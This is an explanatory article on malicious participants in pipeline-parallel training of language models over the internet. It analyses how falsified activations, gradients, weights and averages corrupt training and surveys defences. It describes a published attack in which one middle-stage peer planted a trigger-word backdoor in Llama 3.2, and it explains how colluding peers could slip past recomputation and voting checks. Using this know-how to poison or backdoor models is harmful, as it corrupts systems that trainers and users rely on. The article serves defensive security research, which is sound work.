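# Malicious stage peers in pipeline-parallel training over the internet

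## Training one model in stages on volunteers' computers

Pipeline-parallel training over the internet trains one large neural network on many computers that belong to different people, either volunteers or paid contributors. Each computer holds a few consecutive layers of the network, called a stage, and sends its results over an ordinary internet connection to a computer that holds the next stage. The organisers of an open project cannot inspect these computers, so a participant can send false results, either to sabotage the model or to avoid the work of computing the true ones. A participant who does this is called a malicious stage peer.

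According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), most decentralised training projects give every participant a complete copy of the model, and the notable exception is the company Pluralis Research, which splits the model among participants. Splitting is mostly a way to reduce the memory each participant needs.

### One training step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights (or parameters) are the adjustable numbers in it. Training a language model means repeatedly changing the weights so that the model predicts text better.

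A training step starts with a microbatch, a small group of text passages. In the forward pass, the first layer transforms the microbatch and passes the result, called its activations, to the second layer, and so on to the end. The last layer predicts each next word, and a formula compares these predictions with the actual next words to compute a single number that measures the error, called the loss.

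The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse order, using the chain rule to compute two gradients for each layer. The parameter gradient describes how the loss changes with the layer's own weights. The activation gradient describes how the loss changes with the activations the layer received from the previous layer, and the previous layer uses it to compute its own gradients. Finally, an optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

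### Copies of the model, or slices of it

The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism, in which every machine holds the whole model and processes different text. At each step the machines average their parameter gradients, so all copies make the same update and stay identical.

The averaging is slow over home connections. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) estimate in *SWARM Parallelism* that each participant sends 2 GB per exchange for a model of one billion parameters. Assuming a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbps, Epoch AI finds that the largest model that could synchronise in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters. Researchers have worked around this limit, chiefly by averaging less often.

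Memory is harder to get round. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, works with a model of 7.5 billion parameters in 32 layers, where the weights and optimizer data of one layer come to 2.4 GB. The whole model therefore needs about 77 GB before it has processed a word, and a good consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 has 24 GB. A volunteer can park the surplus in the computer's ordinary memory, at some cost in speed. Ryabinin and colleagues compared that trick with slicing the model, on 16 machines with four layers of the width used in GPT-3, and the parked version took 273 minutes for a batch that the sliced version finished in 168. (With narrower layers the parked version won, 34 minutes against 44.)

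Slicing by layers is pipeline parallelism. Suppose the model has $p$ stages. The machine at stage $s$ holds the weights $\theta_s$, receives the activations $h_{s-1}$, and computes $h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\theta_s)$ for the next stage. On the way back it receives the activation gradient $g_s = \partial L/\partial h_s$, where $L$ is the loss, and computes

$$g_{s-1} = \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\right)^{\top} g_s, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_s} L = \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial \theta_s}\right)^{\top} g_s .$$

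The stage sends the first result back to stage $s-1$ and keeps the second, which is the parameter gradient. Both formulas use $g_s$, which came from one stranger's machine, and their derivatives depend on $h_{s-1}$, which came from another's. So a stage peer that does its own arithmetic correctly will still get a wrong parameter gradient if either input was wrong.

While stage 5 works on one microbatch, stage 4 can already start on the next, so a full pipeline keeps every machine busy.

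### A microbatch's trip through a swarm

A pipeline with one machine per stage would run at the speed of its slowest machine and stop whenever anyone switched off their computer. SWARM, designed by Ryabinin and colleagues, gets around this by putting several peers on each stage. Peers on the same stage are replicas, which hold the same weights and process different microbatches. Lightweight programs called trainer nodes route the microbatches from stage to stage. They need no graphics card and hold no part of the model. Several of the sources call the stage peers workers or servers.

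To run a microbatch through a three-stage model, a trainer node first consults a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store among themselves without a central server, to find which peers currently hold stage 1. It sends the microbatch to one of them and gets activations back. It sends those activations to a peer it picks at stage 2, then sends that peer's output to one at stage 3, which computes the loss. The activation gradients then follow the same route in reverse.

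*AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from Pluralis with routing similar to SWARM's. Stage peers never pass activations directly to each other. The trainer node relays them and keeps a copy of what it sent to each stage. For the backward pass, the trainer sends the saved input and the gradient for the stage's output to the same peer that handled the forward pass. The peer redoes its forward computation from that input, computes the two results above, sends the gradient for its input back to the trainer and adds the parameter gradient to its running total. It stores nothing about the microbatch between the two passes.

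In SWARM, the trainer keeps a running total of processing time for each peer and, when choosing among replicas, picks the one with the smallest total. If machine A takes half as long per microbatch as machine B, A's total grows half as much per microbatch, so A gets twice the work. Ryabinin and colleagues call this stochastic wiring, though their pseudocode contains no random draw. Paths vary because many trainer nodes choose independently, each from its own changing measurements. When a peer fails or takes too long, the trainer bans it and sends the microbatch to a replica, but it does neither when a peer returns a wrong result on time. The ban lasts until the peer next announces itself in the directory, which peers do every few minutes.

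Peers also change stages, because volunteers come and go and a stage that loses too many of them holds up all the others. At a fixed interval, 300 seconds in the main experiment, every peer publishes the length of its work queue. The peer with the shortest queue in the least loaded stage then moves to the most loaded stage and downloads the current weights and optimizer data from the peers already there. Newcomers get their first stage by the same rule. Ryabinin and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation, using 32 hours of records of real machines joining and leaving. With it, the pipeline reached 95.8% of the best possible throughput, compared with 82.7% without it. In the last hour, the figures were 88.9% and 45.4%. In Agora, a central admission service, rather than the peers, assigns each newcomer to a stage that is short of machines.

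Once the peers have together processed a set number of examples, the replicas of each stage average their parameter gradients and all take the same optimizer step, which keeps their weights equal. This exchange covers only that stage's parameters, not the whole model. In Agora, replicas instead take steps on their own gradients and average a small share of their weights from time to time. In both cases, averaging happens only among replicas of the same stage.

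Ryabinin and colleagues ran SWARM for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment. They trained a model with 1.01 billion parameters whose layers share weights, so it takes as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. The loss followed nearly the same curve as in an ordinary data-parallel run on 128 far more powerful processors, which is good evidence that the routing copes with machines dropping out. However, all the machines were rented, and none behaved dishonestly.

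### The traffic between stages

Pipeline parallelism solves the memory problem, but it sends large activations over the network for every microbatch. In Snewin's example, the model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by about 4,000 numbers, and a passage is about 4,000 tokens long. At four bytes per number, one passage produces 67 MB of activations at each stage boundary, which take about 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. If every layer sits on a separate machine, sending activations takes about three minutes in the forward pass alone. An RTX 3090 needs only 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to do the computation between transfers, so it would sit idle about 99% of the time.

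This affects larger models less. When the width of a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) doubles, the amount of data crossing each boundary also doubles, but most of the computing inside each stage quadruples. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, after the principle in physics. In their measurements at 500 Mb/s, a graphics processor spent 18% of its time computing when the layers were 768 numbers wide, and 82% when they were 12,288 wide. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the traffic. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model on home connections, the two effects together are still far from enough.

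Pluralis closes the gap by changing the model. Its subspace networks restrict the layers' output to a small subspace that the model learns during training and that all stages share. An activation vector $h$ can then be written as $h = Uz$, where $U$ is a matrix and $z$ is a short list of coordinates. The sending stage transmits only $z$, and the receiving stage multiplies it by $U$ to recover $h$. For Agora's 8.6-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues give a width of 5,120 and about 51 coordinates, a hundredfold reduction. In Snewin's example, the transfer time falls from 5 seconds to about 0.05, close to the computing time.

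The step loses no information in transit, because $h$ lies in the small space. However, the restriction might limit what the model can learn. Snewin reports that in Pluralis's own experiments, performance was similar to a standard architecture's at 8 billion parameters, and mentions a successful outside replication at 1 billion.

### Why the usual filters stop at the stage boundary

Data parallelism has had defences against dishonest participants for years. The literature calls such a participant a Byzantine peer, meaning one that may behave in any way at all, and the standard defence is robust aggregation: instead of taking a plain average of everyone's parameter gradients, the system uses a rule that discards or limits the outliers. Krum is one example of such a rule. These rules work because all the participants are estimating the same thing. They hold the same weights $\theta$, so each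 honest gradient is

$$g_i = \nabla L(\theta) + \varepsilon_i ,$$

the true gradient plus some noise from the particular text that participant $i$ happened to draw. Honest gradients scatter around one point. A gradient far from the crowd is suspect, and as long as the honest participants form a majority the crowd is in roughly the right place.

Activations passed between stages cannot be combined or compared across replicas in this way. Suppose five replicas of stage 4 are each processing a different text, such as a recipe or a court ruling. Their activations should differ, and the average or median of the five would encode no text at all. Passing it on to stage 5 would waste the honest work of all five. Only one peer computed stage 4's output for the recipe, so no other peer has a value to compare it with. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a Pluralis paper on detecting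 malicious stage peers, gives this as its first reason why the older defences do not carry over.

In one SENTINEL experiment on a model of 0.6 billion parameters, malicious peers sent out stale activations from earlier steps, and a checker compared each peer's activations with the plain average over the replicas at that step. It flagged every malicious peer, but only 23% of its flags were correct. The loss ended at 6.25, compared with 3.83 under a detector that also used information from earlier steps. Activations therefore do share some long-run statistics that a defender can use, as SENTINEL's detector does, but comparing replicas at a single moment is an unreliable way to identify malicious peers.

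Their second reason is the order of the work. A gradient filter acts once per step, after all peers have finished computing, but each later stage needs activations from the stage before it to begin. If an activation is false, the peers after it will produce false outputs even if they compute correctly, and a checker further down the line may see abnormal outputs from an honest peer. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

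Letting the corruption through and then filtering each stage's parameter gradients separately looks unpromising in a swarm. Each replica adds up gradients from many microbatches before it averages, and the trainer nodes scatter the corrupted microbatches across the replicas of later stages. An attacker who corrupts a fair share of the traffic at stage 2 may therefore leave some of the damage in every honest stage 3 replica's total, so that the filter has no clean majority to compare against.

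The older filters are still needed when the replicas of a stage average their parameter gradients. These replicas are in the same position as data-parallel machines, with the same weights and different text. A malicious one can send correct activations and then submit a poisoned parameter gradient, which checks on the traffic between stages would not catch. Robust aggregation within a stage depends on an honest majority in that stage, which may have only a handful of machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave dishonest averaging out of their analysis and point to the existing rules for it. They tried Krum and a second rule of the same kind in place of the plain average, with eight replicas per stage, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.83 to 3.87 and 3.88. The attackers in that run falsified only activations and activation gradients, so it shows that the filters do little harm when combined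 with a defence between stages, but it did not test whether they would stop a poisoned average.

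## What a malicious stage peer can change

A malicious stage peer can damage a training run by poisoning an average, but it also controls the activations it sends forward, the activation gradients it sends back, the weights it holds, the stage state it gives to new peers, and whether it answers requests.

Peers on the first and last stages of the pipeline can do things that peers in the middle can't. A first-stage peer could replace the text, and a last-stage peer, which computes the loss, could report any value for it. In Agora, Pluralis runs both of these stages, and contributors can join only the stages between them. Dolatabadi and colleagues also assume honest machines at both ends, as does *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), which describes an early attack on this kind of training. A malicious peer in the middle sees only long lists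 of numbers, never the text or the model's predictions.

### False activations and false activation gradients

Suppose a model has three stages, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight: 2 at stage 1, 3 at stage 2 and 0.5 at stage 3. The input is 1, the target is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. If all the peers are honest, stage 1 sends 2, stage 2 sends 6, and stage 3 outputs 3, which is 1 below the target and gives a loss of 0.5.

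The backward pass starts from the error, 3 − 4 = −1. Each stage multiplies the gradient it receives by its input to get its parameter gradient, and by its weight to get the activation gradient it sends to the previous stage. Stage 3 gets a parameter gradient of −1 × 6 = −6 and sends back −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Stage 2 gets −0.5 × 2 = −1 and sends back −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. Stage 1, whose input is 1, gets −1.5. All three parameter gradients are negative, so all three weights should increase, as expected when the output is too low.

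Suppose the peer at stage 2 computes 6 but sends −6. Stage 3 multiplies correctly and outputs −3, so the error becomes −7 and the loss rises to 24.5. Every peer then computes the backward pass correctly, including the malicious one, which uses the actual input it received and the weight it holds. The table gives the results for this case and two other ways of cheating at stage 2.

| What the stage 2 peer does | Output | Loss | Stage 1 gradient | Stage 2 gradient | Stage 3 gradient |
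|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes honestly | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −6 |
| Sends forward −6 instead of 6 | −3 | 24.5 | −10.5 | −7 | 42 |
| Sends back 1.5 instead of −1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −6 |
| Holds the weight −3 instead of 3 | −3 | 24.5 | 10.5 | −7 | 42 |

Each parameter's gradient is its stage's input times the error signal coming back. The flipped activation makes both wrong at stage 3, where the input is −6 instead of 6 and the error is −7 instead of −1, so the gradient is seven times too large and has the wrong sign. Stages 1 and 2 had correct inputs, and only the returning signal is wrong for them, so their gradients are seven times too large but have the correct sign.

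When the peer sends 6 forward and falsifies only what it sends back, the output and the loss don't change. Stage 3 has already finished its part, and stage 2 has a correct gradient for its own weight. Only stage 1 updates its weight in the wrong direction.

Real stages hold millions of weights, but errors spread through them in the same way. A false activation changes the input of every later stage, then the loss, and then the backward pass through every stage. A false activation gradient affects only the stages before the attacker, so its reach depends on the attacker's position. In Pluralis's seven-stage model, a peer at stage 6 could mislead five stages this way, and a peer at stage 2 only one. Dolatabadi and colleagues give two reasons why the same attack does different amounts of damage in the forward and backward passes. One is this difference in reach, and the other is that activations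 are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, which gives an attacker more room to alter them. Still, some false activation gradients in their tests wrecked training about as thoroughly as false activations did.

The two attacks also look very different to someone watching the loss. Suppose each stage subtracts a hundredth of its gradient from its weight, and everyone then computes honestly. After an honest update, the model outputs 3.40 and the loss falls to 0.18. After the flipped activation, it outputs 0.52 and the loss is 6.07. After the flipped activation gradient, stages 2 and 3 improve by more than stage 1 gets worse, so the loss still falls to 0.21 and an observer would think training was going well.

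Honest microbatches dilute the false ones in a stage's running total, but a small share of false ones can still cancel them out. In the example, each honest microbatch adds −6 to stage 3's total and each flipped one adds 42, so one flipped microbatch in eight brings the total to zero. With any more, stage 3 moves the wrong way. One malicious peer among eight equally fast replicas would handle one microbatch in eight. Agora's peers clip their gradients before each update, which shrinks any gradient above a size limit but cannot restore its direction. Real networks are less sensitive to flipped activations than this one, partly because they rescale values inside their layers. In tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, flipped activations did much less damage than this arithmetic suggests.

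### How honest peers come to look guilty

In the flipped-activation case, the honest peer at stage 3 outputs −3 instead of 3 and sends back −3.5 instead of −0.5. Because of this cascading effect, a checker that only compares these values with what stage 3 usually produces would flag the honest peer.

A flip this large would also look odd at stage 2, so a checker could catch it there first. Small changes are harder to trace to their source, because errors can grow as they pass through the layers. Say a malicious peer at stage 2 shifts its activations by 5%, each later stage doubles the shift, and the checkers raise an alarm at 15%. Stage 3's output is off by 10% and passes. Stage 4's output is off by 20%, so the checker flags the stage 4 peer, which computed everything correctly, and the attacker stays in the run.

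The same happens in reverse on the backward pass. An honest peer that receives a false activation gradient passes a false one to the stage before it, so suspicion shifts to peers nearer the start of the pipeline.

Routing in a swarm probably makes this worse by spreading the abnormal outputs over many honest peers. A system that bans peers after a few abnormal outputs could remove several honest machines because of one attacker. If the attacker also has well-behaved peers at that later stage, each ban of an honest peer increases the attacker's share of the stage.

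A checker can avoid the mistake by judging each output against the input the peer received. Rerunning stage 3 on −6 gives −3, which clears the peer, but this requires a second computation. SENTINEL's detector uses less computation. Once it flags a peer, it stops counting abnormal outputs against later peers on the same microbatch. This helps only if it flags the attacker, which it would not do in the 5% example.

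### Weights, averages and newcomers

A stage peer can replace its copy of the stage's weights with any values. The last line of the table shows a peer that uses −3 where its weight should be 3. It sends forward the same −6 as the peer that flipped its activation, but it also uses −3 in the backward pass, so stage 1's gradient is 10.5 instead of −10.5. The gradients are now correct for a model whose middle weight is −3, so the honest stages begin adapting to the false weight. One update of the same size as before lowers this altered model's loss from 24.5 to 9.9. If an honest peer with the weight 3 then replaces the malicious one, the other stages will have been adapting to a weight the model no longer uses.

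A checker that reran this peer's computation with the peer's own weights would find no errors. It would need the correct weights, and the obvious source for those is the other replicas.

How far a false weight spreads depends on what the replicas average. SWARM replicas average only parameter gradients, so the false weight stays on its own machine, where it spoils the microbatches that pass through and the gradients that the peer contributes. According to Avraham and colleagues, Agora replicas average a rotating 5% of the stage's weights every 20 steps, covering the whole stage every 400 steps. This pulls the false weight and the honest ones towards each other.

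If four replicas should all have the weight 3 and a malicious one submits 1, the average is 2.5. Agora gives more influence to peers that have processed more training samples since the last round, and each peer keeps its own count. If the three honest replicas report 100 samples each and the malicious one claims 900, the average drops to 1.5. The trainer nodes have records of how much work they sent to each peer, so comparing the claims with those records could expose the false count. The malicious peer can keep an honest copy of the weights for its ordinary traffic, so its activations would not reveal what it submits.

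A malicious peer can also target the machines that compute the average. In Node-0, the software behind Pluralis's earlier public run, each peer averaged one slice of the parameter gradient for the whole group, as Snewin describes. A malicious peer could have returned false values for its entire slice. Robust aggregation would not have helped, because the malicious peer would have applied the rule itself. In Agora, only Pluralis's own machines compute averages, and contributors just send in their weights. Avraham and colleagues give reliability as the reason, since a contributor that vanished mid-round would leave its slice unaveraged, but the arrangement also prevents this attack.

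In SWARM and Node-0, a newcomer downloads the stage's weights and optimizer data from a peer already in the stage. A malicious peer can send false weights, which the newcomer then uses unknowingly. In the three-stage example, the newcomer might receive a weight of −3, send −6 for an input of 2, and be blamed for the wrong output. Optimizer data helps set how far each weight moves, so if only that data is false, a newcomer with correct weights could still ruin them at its next update.

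In Agora, contributors download their starting state from checkpoints that Pluralis's machines save to cloud storage. These checkpoints are usually out of date by the time the download finishes, so a newcomer first receives averaged weights for 400 steps without contributing any. It then processes real microbatches for another 100 steps to bring its optimizer data up to date, and its weights count in the average only after that. Avraham and colleagues designed this process to deal with outdated weights, but it should also remove most false weights, since 400 steps is one full cycle of averaging.

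### Refusal and delay

A malicious peer can also stop answering. One silent peer does little harm, because the trainer nodes use its replicas instead. Similarly, if a peer misses the time limit in an averaging round, Agora drops it and finishes the round without it. Many silent peers do more harm. In Avraham and colleagues' tests on models of about one billion parameters, training suffered once participation in the averaging fell below roughly 85%, and recovered after the failing machines were gone.

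A subtler attack is to respond slowly. A peer that is slow on every request soon gets less work. In Agora, though, it could answer a forward request promptly and then stall on the matching backward request, which only it receives, leaving the earlier stages without their gradients. Each trainer node handles one batch at a time, so the trainer would be stuck until the request timed out.

Peers can also lie about their workload. In SWARM, a false queue length could draw honest machines away from a stage that needs them, and each machine that moves must download the training state for its new stage.

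It is hard to prove that any of this is deliberate, because honest volunteers do the same things by accident. Snewin reports that in Node-0's public run, some machines could sometimes average with only 10% of their peers. A rule strict enough to deter a saboteur would also penalize volunteers with bad internet connections.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to ruin the run by driving the loss up, and may not mind being caught afterwards. False activations work well for this because they reach every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks do their damage within a few steps, so a system that checks only a random sample of the work may notice too late.

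Others want payment or credit for work they have not done. They would rather the model trained normally, since a failing run attracts attention, and any damage is a side effect. Snewin gives the example of a peer that sends random gradients because they take less computation than correct ones. Sending all zeros or resending an activation from an earlier step takes just as little. Flipping the sign of an activation saves no work, because the peer would have to compute the activation first. The most tempting shortcut is probably in the backward pass. In Agora, that pass takes more computation than the forward pass because it repeats the forward computation, and a fake activation gradient leaves the loss on that microbatch unchanged. Where pay depends on reported work, a peer could also exaggerate its sample count.

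An attacker might instead want the finished model to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The attacker then needs the loss to look normal and the change to last until training ends. A false activation lasts for only one microbatch, apart from its effect on the gradients, so the peer's own weights are the natural target.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single stage peer could plant a backdoor in a model. This appears to be the only published test so far. They split the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model into four stages and trained it further on conversations about finance. The attacker held the second stage. It could not see the text or the model's replies, and it could change only its own stage's weights. Its goal was to make the model answer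 harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. With the trigger, the finished model gave unsafe replies to 94% of harmful prompts, compared with about 20% for a model trained the same way without an attacker. The loss during training stayed close to that of the clean run. After a further round of safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of the prompts. The paper states that the attacker must have the original model's weights in advance and must know which layers it will hold. Ersoy and colleagues think the first condition is practically unavoidable when strangers train a model together, and note that an attacker could get around the second by preparing for every possible stage.

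This is good evidence that one middle stage can be enough, at least for a small model, but two things about the set-up helped the attacker. Each stage had only one peer, so there were no honest replicas to dilute the change through averaging. Training also began from a finished model, which the attacker could study beforehand. That isn't possible in a run that starts from random weights, although an attacker might still try something similar late in the run if it could get the other stages' weights. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from Gensyn, where the two lead authors work, warns that learning-based verification systems may provide no security because the attack leaves the training metrics looking normal. This is plausible, but the experiment monitored the loss and the model's replies, and did not run a detector on the traffic between stages.

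## The first published attack, and duplicated computation as the defence

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest experiments on a malicious stage peer, published in *Position* at the machine-learning conference ICML. They fine-tuned several language models on a pipeline of six machines, corrupted the numbers passing between the machines, and proposed a defence in which every stage repeats the work of the stage before it. Their 2023 preprint, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, includes a few details that the conference version leaves out.

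### Corrupting a share of the training steps

The pipeline has one machine per stage and no replicas. Any stage except the first and last may be malicious. The attacker knows how the system works and most details of the training. In each step it corrupts at most one stage, in either the forward or the backward pass. The attack rate is the share of training steps that the attacker corrupts.

In the forward attack, the malicious stage sends $-h_s$ instead of $h_s$, as in the three-stage example. In the backward attack, it sends random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in place of the activation gradient. Since activation gradients are usually much smaller than activations, this noise is probably far larger than the values it replaces.

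Lu and colleagues also warn that a stage peer could compute correctly but try to reconstruct private training text from the numbers it receives. They did not test this attack. Recomputation can't detect it, because the peer sends only correct values.

The models had already gone through ordinary training and had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuning text was Wikipedia articles (WikiText), abstracts from arXiv, or web pages (OpenWebText). The measure of damage was perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for a loss of $L$. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones, so lower is better. These are the results for two models at attack rates of 30% and 70%:

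| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 30% | Forward, 70% | Backward, 30% | Backward, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-350M, WikiText | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| Opt-350M, arXiv | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| Opt-350M, OpenWebText | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, WikiText | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, arXiv | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
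| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At the 70% rate, eleven of the twelve attacked runs ended with a perplexity between 8 and 87 times that of the clean run. The worst case, Opt-350M on OpenWebText, corresponds to a loss of 8.2 instead of 3.7. (Lu and colleagues write that the increase exceeds 200 times, but nothing in their table comes close to that.)

In seven of the twelve 30% runs, the attacked model ended up better than the clean one. Lu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. In their account, the clean models trained for so long that they partly memorised their text, and occasional corrupted steps may have interrupted this. According to the preprint, they had also switched off dropout, which randomly zeroes some activations to reduce overfitting. The clean results are therefore a poor baseline, which hardly matters for the 70% runs, where the damage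 is very large, but makes the 30% runs hard to interpret.

A 70% attack rate is plausible in a swarm because a microbatch can meet attackers at several stages. One malicious peer among eight replicas would handle only an eighth of its stage's traffic. But if a quarter of the peers are malicious and a microbatch crosses five untrusted stages, as in Agora, the chance that it meets at least one malicious peer is $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%.

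### Making each stage recompute its neighbour's work

In the defence, each stage holds its own layers plus a copy of the previous stage's layers. A stage sends forward both the input it received and the output it computed. The next stage runs the copied layers on that input, compares the result with the forwarded output, and runs its own layers only if they match.

In the three-stage example, stage 3 would hold stage 2's weight of 3 as well as its own weight of 0.5. An honest stage 2 sends its input and output, (2, 6), and stage 3 checks that 3 × 2 = 6. If stage 2 sends (2, −6), the check fails and stage 3 raises an alert. If stage 2 instead sends (−2, −6), the check passes because 3 × −2 = −6. To catch this, stage 1 also sends its output directly to stage 3, over a link that Lu and colleagues call a jumping connection. Stage 3 can then detect that stage 1 produced 2, not −2.

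An alert from stage 3 doesn't prove that stage 2 cheated. Stage 3 may be raising a false alarm, or stage 1 may have sent different values to stages 2 and 3 to frame stage 2. Lu and colleagues rule out framing with a trusted central server that relays all traffic. Each stage sends its output to the server once, and the server passes each pair of input and output to the next stage. Stage 1 can no longer send two versions, so the culprit must be stage 2 or stage 3. In a swarm, the trainer nodes already relay the traffic, so they could do this job if the organisers run them.

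After an alert, Lu and colleagues skip the suspect stages. Discarding the step and rerunning it on the same text would be simpler, but it would waste the finished work and leave the later stages idle. If stage 4 of six raises an alert, the server bypasses stages 3 and 4 and sends stage 2's output directly to stage 5. Stage 5 can still use this output because each transformer layer adds a correction to its input and keeps the same width. The idea comes from stochastic depth, a training method that skips random layers.

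The skip leaves the layers of stages 2, 3 and 4 without an update, which is half of a six-stage model. Stage 3 holds the second copy of stage 2's layers and can't update it, because it takes no part in the step. Stage 2 must therefore leave its own layers unchanged to keep the two copies identical. For the same reason, stage 5 does not update its copy of stage 4's layers.

Lu and colleagues tested this recovery with four models on two kinds of text, using the forward attack at a reported rate of 50%. Under attack, final perplexity was between 185 and 3,985 without the defence and between 19 and 62 with it. In all eight cases, the defended model also had lower perplexity than the clean one. Bloom-560M on arXiv abstracts, for example, reached 22.5 under attack with the defence and 67.2 with no attack. Lu and colleagues suggest that skipping layers reduced overfitting. This is plausible, particularly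 since they could not use dropout, whose random zeroes would have made the two copies disagree. The results do not show how much skipping would harm a well-tuned run. A clean run that skipped layers at random would have helped to answer that.

They also compared skipping with restarting on two models and two kinds of text. Skipping gave a lower training loss at most points. They measured progress in training steps, not hours.

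### What "100% detection" depends on

Lu and colleagues claim that their check detects an attack within the same training step with 100% probability. They support this with a logical argument and report no experimental counts of missed attacks or false alarms.

The logic fails if neighbouring stages collude. Suppose stages 2 and 3 both belong to the attacker. Stage 2 sends −6, and stage 3 raises no alert and computes correctly from −6. Stage 4 finds nothing wrong, because it only checks that stage 3's output follows from −6. If a quarter of all peers collude and the organisers assign stages at random, there is a 1 in 16 chance that both peers in any given neighbouring pair are colluding. A pipeline with 14 untrusted stages is slightly more likely than not to contain at least one such pair.

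Skipping depends on the same assumption. When the server sends stage 2's output to stage 5, stage 5 can't check it because it has no copy of stage 2's layers. Only stage 3 checked that output, and stage 3 is one of the two suspects.

The checker also needs the right weights, and it can't get them from the peer it is checking. Lu and colleagues require the two copies to stay identical throughout training but don't explain how. If stage 3 computes the updates itself, tampering at stage 2 should show up as a mismatch, and the scheme might then catch even the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted.

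For the backward pass, Lu and colleagues say only that the procedure mirrors the forward one. Taken literally, this means that stage 1 checks the activation gradient coming back from stage 2, for which it needs a copy of stage 2's layers. Each machine would then hold three stages' layers rather than two. Stage 3 could do this check instead, without any extra layers. It already has stage 2's layers and input, and the gradient it sent back, so the server would only have to send it what stage 2 returned.

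Finally, detecting an attack does not identify the attacker. A malicious stage that raised a false alarm at every step would keep three stages' layers from learning without sending any false numbers. The organisers would have to replace one of the two suspects and see whether the alarms stopped.

### The cost in memory and speed

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs more GPU storage and slows training, but they did not measure either effect. As a rough estimate, at the 2.4 GB per layer in Snewin's example, a four-layer stage would grow from 9.6 GB to 19.2 GB, which nearly fills a 24 GB card. Without the duplicates, the same card could hold eight layers of its own, so the scheme needs about twice as many machines.

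Each layer's computation also happens twice, so a given set of machines trains at about half the speed, the figure Dolatabadi and colleagues use when comparing duplication with SENTINEL. The traffic into each stage doubles because the stage now receives an input and an output instead of one set of activations. Snewin's uncompressed activations would then take 10 seconds per passage at each boundary instead of 5.

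A swarm can avoid using extra memory because the replicas of a stage already hold the same weights. A trainer node could send the same input to two replicas and compare their outputs. This would still require the extra computing and most of the extra traffic.

### From two copies to a vote

Two copies of a computation can reveal that a peer returned a false result, but not which peer. With three, the trainer node can accept the result that at least two copies share. This works as long as most of the peers it happens to pick are honest.

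Suppose a fraction $f$ of the peers collude, all giving the same false answer, and the trainer picks peers at random from a large pool. The majority is false when at least two of three, or at least three of five, are colluders:

$$P_3 = 3f^2(1-f) + f^3, \qquad P_5 = 10f^3(1-f)^2 + 5f^4(1-f) + f^5 .$$

For $f = 1/4$, these come to 15.6% and 10.4%. Without voting, 25% of the outputs would be false, so tripling the computation only reduces this to 15.6%. Getting it below 1% would take 19 copies. Voting works much better when fewer peers collude. If one peer in ten colludes, three copies give a false majority 2.8% of the time.

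Voting also has to succeed at every stage. With five untrusted stages and a quarter of peers colluding, 57% of microbatches would pass through at least one stage where colluders win the vote with three copies per stage, and 42% with five.

In a small stage, the exact number of colluders matters more than their average share. If a stage has eight replicas and exactly two are colluders, duplicating the computation on three randomly chosen replicas gives a false majority 10.7% of the time. Using five replicas never does, because a false majority would need three colluders.

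The trainer could instead accept an answer only when all copies agree, and discard the microbatch otherwise. With two copies, a false answer gets through only if both peers collude, which happens 6.3% of the time for $f = 1/4$. This is safer than a three-way majority and takes less computing, but the trainer would discard 37.5% of microbatches if the colluders always lied. A running tally of disagreements would soon distinguish those colluders from honest peers, because they would disagree with their partners three times out of four, compared with one in four for honest peers.

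The tally fails if the colluders know who shares a task with whom. They then lie only when they hold both copies, so no disagreement appears. Majority voting makes this worse, because two colluders can outvote an honest third peer and make it look like the liar. The threat model in *ByzShield* (2020), a data-parallel system in which several workers process each portion of the data, includes attackers who know every participant's assignment and can collude. In a swarm, peers don't see the assignments, but colluders on the same stage could work them out by comparing the inputs they receive.

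### Checking only a sample

Recomputing a random 5% of the microbatches costs about 5% extra instead of 100%. If a peer corrupts $n$ microbatches, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n ,$$

which reaches about 95% at $n = 60$. This assumes that the machine doing the recheck is honest. If the trainer uses random replicas for it and a quarter of them cover for the attacker, the chance falls to about 90%.

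Sampling works well against peers who fake many results over a long period to save work, because they are almost certain to be caught eventually. It is much weaker against sabotage, because on average the first corrupted microbatch to be checked is the twentieth, and by then the previous nineteen have already entered the weight updates. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling for this reason. A 95% chance of catching an attacker within five corrupted microbatches would mean rechecking about 45% of all the work, which gives up much of the saving.

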